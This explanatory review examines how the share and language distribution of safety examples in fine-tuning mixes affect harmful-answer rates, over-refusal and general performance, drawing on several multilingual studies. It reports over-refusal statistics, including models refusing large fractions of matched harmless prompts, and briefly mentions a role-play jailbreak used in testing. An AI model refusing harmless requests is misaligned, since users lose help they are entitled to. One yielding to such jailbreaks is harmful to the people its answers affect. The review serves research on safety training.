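# Balancing Harmlessness and General Performance in Multilingual Safety Training Data

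## What a multilingual safety training mix is and how its effects are measured

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. During pretraining, it learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents. It gains a broad knowledge of language and facts, but does not yet reliably answer questions or decline harmful ones. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Most of these show ordinary tasks, such as summarising a letter or solving an equation, and some show how to respond when a user asks for help with something harmful.

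A multilingual safety training mix is a set of training examples, some of them about safety, for a model that serves speakers of several languages. Its developers have to decide how much of the mix should be about safety and how to divide the safety examples among the languages. If there are too few safety examples, the model may help with harmful requests, perhaps only in some of its languages, and if there are too many, it may refuse harmless requests or get worse at ordinary tasks.

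### Why language became part of the problem

Public safety data is mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published by mid-December 2024 and found that 113 (78.5%) were in English only and ten were in Chinese only. Most of the datasets (112) were tests, and only six contained example conversations written to teach a model good behaviour. Developers therefore had almost no public sources of ready-made safety examples in languages such as Hindi or Swahili.

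Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, tested four chat models on the same 2,800 items in up to ten languages, with professional translators checking the wording. On average, 8.0% of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 22.9% in the other languages. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found the same kind of gap between higher-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and lower-resource ones, which have little. They tried to close it by training a model on translated safety examples, but this helped much less in the lower-resource languages. They traced the difference to pretraining, in which the model had seen little text in those languages.

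A language with many speakers can still be low-resource for a given model. For example, Chinese made up only 0.13% of the pretraining data of Llama 2, one of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Safety research has been as skewed toward English as the data. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing. Safety papers on English alone outnumbered all other safety papers by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

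*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review of 50 studies, describes a field that still develops its methods mostly on English data and creates its datasets mostly by translation. The review excluded English-only studies, so its count cannot show whether the English share has shrunk since 2024.

### How fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse

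The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce chosen example answers. A safety example for SFT is a harmful request together with the answer the developer would like to see, often a polite refusal. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to shrink a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)$$

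Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ is the example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with current weights $\theta$ gives that answer after the prompt. The loss would be zero if the model had probability 1 of producing the example word for word.

SFT has no way to show the model an answer to avoid. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Before it, the usual way to learn from preferences was to train a second model to score answers and then to improve the first by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss can do the work of both steps:

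$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In words:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as SFT left it.
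- $g(y)$ is the gain of an answer $y$: above 0 if the model in training finds it likelier than the reference model does, below 0 if less likely.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

The fraction inside $g$ compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was before DPO began. At the start the two models are identical, so the fraction equals 1 for both answers, both gains are 0, and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer's gain rises relative to the other's. Because it depends only on the difference between the gains, it can fall even while both answers become less likely, provided the dispreferred answer's probability falls by a larger factor. With a large $\beta$, a small shift is enough to lower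 the loss, and the model stays close to where it started. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have more influence on each update.

What the model learns depends on who or what picked the preferred answer in each pair. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built over 4,000 pairs in each of 12 European languages. In every pair the preferred answer is a refusal and the other is an unsafe reply, so the set contains no harmless requests that deserve an answer. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) took 100 harmful prompts per language from a collection by native speakers, half of them about local harms that only someone who knows the culture would recognise. One model wrote variants of the prompts, two models answered them, and a further model, GPT-4, chose the better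 answer. The preferred answer in this set may be a refusal or just the less bad of two poor replies.

### Share, number and language distribution

Three properties of a mix are easy to confuse. The safety share is the fraction of fine-tuning examples that teach a model how to respond to harmful requests. The other two are the number of these safety examples and their language distribution, meaning how they are divided among languages. A hypothetical mix of 10,000 examples, with safety data in English, Hindi and Swahili, shows how each property can change while the other two stay the same.

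| Mix | All examples | Safety examples | Safety share | English / Hindi / Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% | 500 / 500 / 500 |
| New distribution | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% | 1,300 / 100 / 100 |
| New share | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 500 / 500 / 500 |
| New number | 20,000 | 3,000 | 15% | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| New share and number | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |

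The share is the number of safety examples divided by the size of the whole mix, so changing it also changes the number of safety examples, the number of general examples, or both. To double the share while keeping the same 1,500 safety examples, the developer must remove 5,000 of the 8,500 general ones. If the model then gets worse at arithmetic, the cause may be the loss of general data rather than the safety data. If the total stays at 10,000 instead, as in the last row, the share and number of safety examples double together, and comparing the result with the starting point cannot separate their effects.

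Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on three datasets made up entirely of safety data. One had 34,668 examples spread evenly over twelve languages, one had 17,334 in six higher-resource languages, and one had 2,889 in English. The twelve-language set is twelve times the size of the English one, so if it produces a safer model, the extra languages, the extra data or both could be the reason. Aakanksha and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the share of safety data, since the sizes of their 15% and 100% mixes imply that each contains 5,457 safety examples.

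### What the outcome measures capture and miss

The harmful-answer rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the percentage of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%, but so would one that answered every request with gibberish. The second case matters in lower-resource languages, where models more often misunderstand the question. Shen and colleagues therefore sorted answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and left the irrelevant ones out of the rate. For example, if 100 harmful prompts yield 20 harmful answers, 50 refusals and 30 nonsense answers, the rate is 20% of all answers but 29% of the relevant ones.

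Over-refusal, or false refusal, means refusing a harmless request. The most precise way to test for it is with matched harmless prompts, which are worded almost like harmful ones. For example, a question about getting into one's own house without a key matches one about getting into a neighbour's. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produced many such prompts by blanking out the phrase that makes a request harmful, translating the rest, and filling the blank once with a harmful phrase and once with a harmless one. Their results for four openly available models show what is missed when refusals are measured on only the harmful or only the harmless prompts.

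| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated | Matched harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B has excellent results in every column except the last. Olmo performs very well in English but worse in other languages. Gemma went against the expected pattern in this test, giving harmful answers more often in English than in other languages.

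Over-refusal rates also have limitations. A model that answers every prompt scores 0%, even if its answers are dangerous. The labels can also be unreliable. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check a sample, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful. Some apparent over-refusals may therefore be reasonable refusals. Results can also differ greatly between tests. The instruction-tuned Apertus-8B refused 10.3% of the matched harmless prompts but 82.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench, another over-refusal test. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge model classified about a fifth of those OR-Bench prompts as harmful.

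General performance is quality on tasks unrelated to safety. Researchers measure it with knowledge or mathematics tests, translation scores, or win rates, the percentage of comparisons in which a model's answer beats another model's. None of these measures harm, and no single one can replace the others. After SFT on Neuwinger and colleagues' data, the same Apertus model fell only from 61.6% to 60.1% on a broad knowledge test but from 63.3% to 50.3% on school mathematics. Multiple-choice exams also cannot detect whether a model has started answering Latvian questions in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore also tracked language consistency, the percentage of answers given in the language of the question, and wrote 50 everyday prompts per language to check fluency.

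An average over languages can hide poor results in some of them. Yong and colleagues reworked the 2023 results of Wang and colleagues to show each model's worst language beside its average. ChatGPT had the best average, with 85.6% of answers harmless, but fell to 62.6% in its worst language. PaLM-2, a Google model, averaged 82.2% and scored 70.1% in its worst language. Which model was safer depends on whether the average or the worst language matters more.

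The usual way to compare options on several measures is to find the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Choosing one option on the frontier over another means accepting a worse result on one measure for a better result on another.

Of the four models in the table, only Qwen and Gemma are on the frontier for translated harmful answers and over-refusal. If harmful answers in English are added as a third measure, all four are on the frontier, because GPT-OSS and Olmo scored 0.0% on that measure and Qwen scored 0.5%. The English test had 200 prompts, so this change depends on a difference of one answer.

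### Who decides whether an answer is harmful

Most research groups can't afford to pay people to read tens of thousands of answers in dozens of languages, so they use a model judge, a language model that labels answers as harmful or as refusals, or picks the better of two answers. Known biases of these judges include favoring longer answers and their own output. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges' verdicts on the same content in different languages and found them inconsistent, especially in lower-resource languages. Using larger judges or judges with multilingual training did not improve consistency.

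Researchers often don't check LLM judges in the languages where the judges are weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) surveyed 33 papers and found that 23 had compared the judge's ratings with human ratings or trusted labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight had made no such comparison, including three that used the judge on lower-resource languages. Fifteen relied on a single family of judge models.

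A newer model can be a less accurate judge. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge answers translated into English, and human checkers agreed with it in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. In 100 cases where ChatGPT and the more advanced GPT-4 disagreed, ChatGPT was right 76 times. Most of GPT-4's errors were safe answers that it labeled unsafe. To guard against such errors, Krasnodębska and colleagues used two judges, with a third for cases where they disagreed.

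Aakanksha and colleagues compared GPT-4's harm judgments with those of native speakers, who labeled answers from four versions of a model in six languages. GPT-4 judged 30.8% of the starting model's answers harmful, while the native speakers judged 56.7% harmful. After SFT, the figures were 11.2% and 25.6%. GPT-4 flagged about half as many answers as the speakers did, but both ranked the four versions in the same order. Comparisons between training mixes under one judge are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, though agreement pooled over six languages does not guarantee agreement in each one.

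## Experiments that vary the total share of safety data

To find out how much safety data a model needs, researchers train copies of it on mixes with different shares of safety data and compare the results. The most informative multilingual experiment of this kind came from Cohere's research lab in 2024. Two smaller experiments from 2023, one in English and one in ten languages, had most of the same difficulties.

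### Early experiments

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to a fixed set of 20,000 English instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday tasks. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe answer by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Safety data made up at most 9% of the mix. The researchers trained three models with SFT and got similar results, so they reported mainly on LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta.

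Without safety data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the training mix, reduced it substantially. General performance hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples, and its scores on two other benchmarks changed about as little.

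The extra safety data also caused over-refusal, which did not show up in the benchmarks. Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of them.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. The set consisted of 50 English examples, 30% of them about safety, and their translations into the other nine languages. Fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%. When they added a jailbreak before the same prompts, telling the model to play a character who never refuses, fine-tuning cut the rate from 80.9% to 60.0%.

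They then repeated the training with other shares of safety data. They used XNLI and X-CSQA as proxies for general performance. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and X-CSQA is a set of commonsense questions.

| Safety share | Safe answers, plain harmful prompts | Safe answers, with jailbreak | XNLI accuracy | X-CSQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
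| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 23.3% | 47.2% |

Deng and colleagues read this as a trade-off, since average safety rose at every step while average accuracy fell from 46.7% to 35.3%. The individual results are less consistent. A 30% share of safety data improved safety a lot on plain prompts but not at all against the jailbreak. Accuracy on the commonsense questions fell, rose and fell again, but with only 180 questions per test, swings of several points can be due to chance. The largest loss was on XNLI, where the model trained on safety data alone scored 23%. Guessing would score about 33%, because the test has three possible answers. The model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form at least some of the time, which is a different problem from no longer understanding the languages.

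### Three mixes in six languages

In a much larger experiment in 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues trained an early version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters, in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Cohere had not optimised this early version for safety. The 5,457 safety examples were the synthetic pairs generated from native speakers' prompts. They also trained versions of the model on only local harms or only global harms, which people recognise everywhere.

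For general data, they took 10,000 English prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, and used a translation model to translate them into the other languages. Machine translation tends to sound stilted, and a model can learn to write that way. They therefore generated a new version of each translated answer with Command R+, a larger Cohere model, and had GPT-4 choose the better of the two. GPT-4 chose the new answer 80% of the time in Spanish but only 43% of the time in Hindi, so most of the Hindi training answers were translations.

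They trained on three mixes, with safety shares of 0%, 15% and 100%. For each mix, they applied SFT to the preferred answers, then DPO to the pairs. To measure harm, they translated the English test prompts into the other five languages, so every language got the same questions, and had GPT-4 label the answers. To measure general performance, they used 200 ordinary prompts per language and had GPT-4 judge whether the trained model's answer or the base model's was better. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up mainly about merging separately trained models, lists the results for all three mixes.

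| Safety share | Safety + general examples | Harm reduction, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harm reduction, DPO after SFT | Win rate, DPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 + about 60,000 | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% | 5,457 + 30,000 | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 5,457 + 0 | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |

The reductions are relative to the base model, which gave harmful answers to 31.3% of the prompts, so a 56.6% reduction leaves a rate of 13.6%.

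The SFT results look like the familiar trade-off, in which harm and the win rate both fall as the safety share rises. There is no trade-off under DPO. The model trained with DPO on safety data alone beat the other five on both measures, although Aakanksha and colleagues had expected a safety-only mix to impair general performance.

The scoring method is one plausible explanation for why training only on harmful prompts improved the model's results on ordinary ones. GPT-4 picked the preferred answers in the training data and then judged the finished models. The candidate answers came from Command R+ and a 35-billion-parameter Aya model, both larger than the model being trained. A model that imitates the preferred answers may pick up a writing style that GPT-4 favors on any subject. If so, the 75% win rate is good evidence that GPT-4 preferred the model's answers but only weak evidence that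 the model had become more capable.

Even without examples from the safety set, training on general data cut harmful answers by about 40%, almost three quarters of the reduction that the 15% mix achieved. Models that already had safety training generated or approved the general answers, which may have carried over some of their caution. Neither paper tested this explanation. If it is right, a "0% safety" mix still contains some safety training, and the same mix with answers from models with less safety training might reduce harm less.

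The choice of answers mattered at least as much as the share of safety data. In one variant, Aakanksha and colleagues trained on a randomly chosen answer from each pair instead of the preferred one. With 15% safety data, this raised the harmful-answer rate from 13.6% to 21.0%. That is higher than the rate for preferred answers with no safety data, which works out at about 18.4%.

DPO's results also depended heavily on the starting model. Skipping SFT and applying DPO directly to the base model raised harmful-answer rates by 8 to 10 percentage points in all three mixes. With the 15% mix, it also lowered the win rate against the base model from 71% to 48%. The DPO model still won more comparisons than it lost, because the base model won 39% and the other 13% were ties.

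### Results by language, on translation and with human raters

All six languages became safer with the 15% mix, by very different amounts. These are the harmful-answer rates on the translated prompts, with the relative reduction worked out from them:

| Language | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Reduction after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.2% | 11.5% | 11.6% | 69% |
| Russian | 28.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 58% |
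| Arabic | 30.0% | 12.9% | 12.6% | 58% |
| Spanish | 33.5% | 15.6% | 15.1% | 55% |
| Hindi | 26.9% | 14.2% | 15.5% | 43% |
| French | 31.8% | 15.5% | 18.4% | 42% |

The languages ranked differently on the prompts that native speakers had written. Harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic, 72.4% in Hindi and only 32.1% in French, which also improved least on the translated prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues suggested that their method helps most in languages that the base model had seen little of. The results on the translated prompts don't support this, since English improved most there and Hindi was close to the bottom. The researchers had built the translated set as a control because native speakers may write harsher prompts in one language than in another. It is the fairer basis for comparing languages, though the native prompts are closer to what people really type.

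Translation quality, the other measure of general performance, fell with each stage of training. The researchers scored translations with spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. From English into the other languages, the base model scored 32.3, the SFT model 29.5 and the model after both stages 25.7. In the opposite direction, the scores were 37.8, 32.5 and 29.5. The model after both stages had the best win rate of any trained on the 15% mix, but its translation scores were the lowest, about a fifth below the base model's. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of translation examples in the training data. They reported translation scores only for this mix, so the results don't show whether a larger safety share would have made the loss bigger or smaller.

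The human check also covered only the 15% mix, so the 100% results under DPO rely on GPT-4's ratings alone. Native speakers judged 56.7% of the base model's answers harmful, and 30.5% after SFT followed by DPO, a 46% reduction. GPT-4's figures for the same sample were 30.8% and 14.4%, a 53% reduction. Both the native speakers and GPT-4 rated SFT alone safer than SFT followed by DPO.

### Problems with comparing the three mixes

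The mixes differ in more than their safety share. Going from 0% to 15% adds 5,457 safety examples but also removes half of the general ones, so the slight fall in the SFT win rate could come from either change. The step from 15% to 100% is easier to interpret because the safety examples stay the same and only the general data is removed. Harm fell further at that step under both methods, even though no safety data was added. The 30,000 general examples seem to have diluted the effect of the safety examples, though the safety-only runs also differed in the total amount of data.

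Some of the gaps in win rate are too small to trust. Each win rate rests on 1,200 comparisons, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of three points or more between two equally good models. The fall from 70.0% to 64.8% under SFT is probably real, but neither of the two steps that make it up is convincing by itself. The rise from 71.0% to 75.0% under DPO is borderline. The true uncertainty may well be greater, because the prompts are six translations of the same 200 prompts.

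Cohere also tested only three shares. In the English experiment of Bianchi and colleagues, less than 5% safety data gave most of the safety benefit, and all of their mixes fell between Cohere's first two shares. Cohere's results therefore can't show whether 3% would have done nearly as well as 15%, or whether the best mix lies somewhere between 15% and 100%.

The most serious omission is over-refusal, which Aakanksha and colleagues did not report in the main text or the appendices. The win rates make it unlikely that any of these models refused ordinary requests on a large scale, since GPT-4 would probably not have preferred refusals to useful answers. But they provide little evidence about how the models handled harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues found that over-refusal of such prompts can become severe while scores on ordinary tasks stay the same, so the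 apparent absence of a trade-off under DPO may only mean that over-refusal increased and nobody measured it.

### Finer scans of the mix

More recent work has filled some of these gaps, mostly one language at a time. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. After general fine-tuning on 291,223 examples, they added a separate SFT stage for safety, where they varied the fraction of general data between 10% and 60% and tried to hold everything else constant.

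Over-refusal did not change steadily in one direction as the general fraction grew, and the curve bent at 40% to 50%. An experiment with three widely spaced mixes could easily miss such a bend. These percentages aren't directly comparable to Cohere's shares because they cover only the second stage. The safety share across both stages would be far lower.

Menezes and colleagues also took more care over test size than most. They tested an earlier version of the model on 16 harmful prompts and 34 harmless ones. With 16 prompts, even a score of 93.8% is not reliably better than one of 75%. They later increased the test to 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. On this larger test, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the final model's safety score was 94.1%, higher than the upper bound for each of the four other Portuguese models they compared it with.

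DPO worked much less well for them than for Cohere. They tried it three times across two generations of the model, and it never stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training measure of how well the model separated preferred from dispreferred answers reached a perfect 1.0, but the answers it wrote did not change. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. SFT on safety examples finally worked. Cohere's finding that DPO avoids the trade-off may therefore depend on the model, the pairs and the SFT stage before it.

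### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Many developers start from a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for a narrow task. This can weaken the refusals even when the task data is harmless, and a common remedy is to mix in some safety examples. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models and seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and programming. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, using one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. They chose the safety examples either at random or with their own selection method. The table gives the average harmful-answer rates over the seven tasks.

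| Model | Task data only | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

When safety data made up the same share of training, randomly chosen examples from Aegis made Llama3 much safer, while those from BeaverTails nearly tripled how often it gave harmful answers. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points.

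The selection method looks for examples that teach the model something it does not already do. Zhang and colleagues first collected 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 with compliant answers, and averaged the model's internal states over each group. For any prompt and answer $d$, they then computed a refusal score at every layer $l$ of the network:

$$s^l(d) = \cos\big(h^l(d),\, C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d),\, C_c^l\big)$$

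Here $h^l(d)$ is the model's internal state at the end of the answer, $C_r^l$ is the average state for refusals, and $C_c^l$ is the average for compliant answers. The cosine measures how closely two states point in the same direction, so the score is positive when the state is more like a refusal than a compliant answer. They averaged the score over all layers for the dataset's answer, then subtracted the same average for the model's own answer. They added the examples with the largest difference to the mix.

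Two of their cases show how this works. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.140 and the model's own answer scored −0.100. The difference of 0.240 marks the example as useful. For a question about slipping an insect into someone's food, the model already refused, scoring 0.164, while the dataset's supposedly safe answer complied with the request and scored −0.108. The difference is −0.271, and training on that example would teach the model to stop refusing. Such examples are a likely reason why randomly chosen examples from a noisy dataset did so much damage.

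Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data, in models they fine-tuned on school mathematics. They measured over-refusal with the full XSTest, from which Bianchi and colleagues had taken their 50 harmless prompts. Settings that lowered the harmful-answer rate generally raised over-refusal. A larger share of BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A few Aegis examples brought most of the benefit, and adding more sometimes raised the harmful-answer rate again, perhaps because the model overfitted to the particular risks in the examples.

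These results are hard to apply to a multilingual mix. All of the safety and over-refusal tests were in English, as were six of the seven tasks; the seventh was translation between English and Chinese. The models had also already been through safety training, so the experiment concerns how to preserve refusal behavior, whereas Cohere's concerns how to create it. The experiment does show that the share of safety data means little without information about what the examples contain. Bad examples could be harder to spot in a multilingual mix, where many examples are machine translations that nobody has read.

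The wording of both the requests and the answers in safety examples also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that examples phrased as questions ("How do I…?") protected a model less well against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") than examples phrased as instructions did. Deng and colleagues suspected that their short, formulaic refusals contributed to the loss of general performance, and they proposed fuller explanations. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested a related idea by training models on refusal statements alone, explanations of why the request is a problem, or both, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. At every size, the models trained only on explanations wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests.

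## Experiments that vary how safety data is divided among languages

A developer with a few thousand safety examples has to choose which languages to put them in. English is the easiest choice because most public safety data is already in English. English data would be enough if a model that learned to refuse in English also refused in every other language. Krasnodębska and colleagues used RefusEU, their dataset of preference pairs in 12 European languages, to test whether this happens.

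### Four mixes and two model sizes

They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as higher-resource languages, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as lower-resource ones. They set aside 1,400 test prompts per language, leaving 2,889 training pairs in each. They then used DPO to train copies of two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on four data mixes. Other developers had already removed the refusals from both models. The table shows the average harmful-answer rate in each group of languages.

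| Training data | Pairs | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| Balanced, 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
| No English, 11 languages | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| Higher-resource only, 6 languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
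| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |

For the 70B model, the balanced mix was clearly best. In the lower-resource languages, the model trained only on English gave harmful answers almost twelve times as often as the one trained on the balanced mix. The gap was largest in Slovenian, where the rates were 19.8% and 1.5%. Even so, English-only training cut the average rate of harmful answers in other languages from 68.7% to 9.1%. Meta's original 70B model, with its refusals intact, gave harmful answers to 4.4% of the same prompts.

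For the 8B model, the balanced mix did worst in the lower-resource languages, behind even English-only training. It also had the highest average rate over all 12 languages, 3.52%, while the mix without English had the lowest, 2.13%. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mix gave the lowest rates for both model sizes, but their table supports this only for the 70B model. NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, repeats the claim for both sizes on the project's web page.

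Each lower-resource average covers 8,400 prompts, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain a gap of 2.7 points. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because the researchers report only one run per mix and some of the results look erratic. For example, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of Polish prompts after training on the higher-resource mix, which contains no Polish, but to 8.3% after training on the mix without English, which contains 2,889 Polish pairs.

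### Number and distribution changed together

The balanced mix is twelve times the size of the English-only one, and every run went through its data three times, so the balanced run also made about twelve times as many updates to the model. Too little data may therefore explain some or all of the 70B model's poor results after English-only training. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not run a clean test, which would compare 2,889 English pairs with a mix of the same size that has about 240 pairs in each of the 12 languages.

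Too little data can't explain the 8B results, because the 8B model did better in the lower-resource languages with the smallest mix than with the largest. The longer training itself may have damaged the smaller model. Another possible explanation is that the 8B model often refused in a language other than the user's, which the harmful-answer rate doesn't measure.

The mix without English has only 8% fewer pairs than the balanced mix, which makes these two the closest in size. Comparing them therefore gives a fairly good idea of what the English examples contribute beyond adding to the number of pairs. For the 70B model, leaving out English raised the average harmful-answer rate from 0.5% to 2.0% and the rate in English from 0% to 2.4%. For the 8B model, it raised the rate in English from 1.2% to 2.5% but lowered it in most other languages.

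### Training on one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages separately. Including the English-only run, this gives 12 single-language runs with the same number of pairs. The averages below are calculated from the rates they report for each language.

| Training language | Harmful answers, average of 12 languages | Harmful answers in the training language | Harmful answers in that language after English training |
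|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| French | 3.5% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| German | 5.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 8.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Czech | 8.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Slovenian | 10.8% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Italian | 10.8% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Slovak | 11.2% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Lithuanian | 15.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Latvian | 20.8% | 8.1% | 6.2% |

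Training on English alone gave the best average results, and training on Latvian alone gave the worst by a wide margin. For seven of the 11 other languages, training on English worked better than training on the language itself. For example, the model gave fewer harmful answers in Latvian after training on 2,889 English pairs than after training on the same number of Latvian pairs.

Differences in the quality of the pairs between languages may explain some of this. A researcher checked 100 pairs per language. The preferred answer was always a safe refusal, but the dispreferred answer was dangerous in only 63 of the Latvian pairs and 57 of the German, compared with 93 of the English. The model learns less about what to avoid from a pair with no dangerous answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because French was the second-best training language even though only 63 of its pairs had a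 dangerous answer. The researcher read the pairs in machine translation, which would hide most language errors. For example, the paper's sample Slovak refusal opens with "Omlouvám sa", which combines a Czech verb with a Slovak pronoun.

The comparison with Latvian also fits a finding about refusal directions, which are patterns in a model's internal states that researchers can strengthen or weaken to make the model refuse more or less. Ivanova (2026) found in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that directions taken from languages in which a model is poorly aligned do not reliably change its refusals in any language.

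### Transfer between related languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers more effectively between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. They point out that the harmful-answer rates in each pair are similar after the same training. Latvian training, for example, left rates of 26% in Spanish and 22% in Portuguese, while English training brought both below 0.5%. This shows that training in a third language affects Spanish and Portuguese similarly, but not that data in one is a good substitute for data in the other.

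The results of the single-language runs are mixed on that second question. After Spanish training, the rate in Portuguese was 1.9%, much lower than in any other language except Spanish itself. Slovak training worked slightly better in Czech than in Slovak. But English training lowered the rate in Portuguese to 0.4%, and French training lowered it to 0.8%. In Czech, training on French, English or German worked better than training on Slovak or Polish. A developer with only Spanish data can expect it to help most in Portuguese, after Spanish itself, but English data would have protected Portuguese speakers better in these runs.

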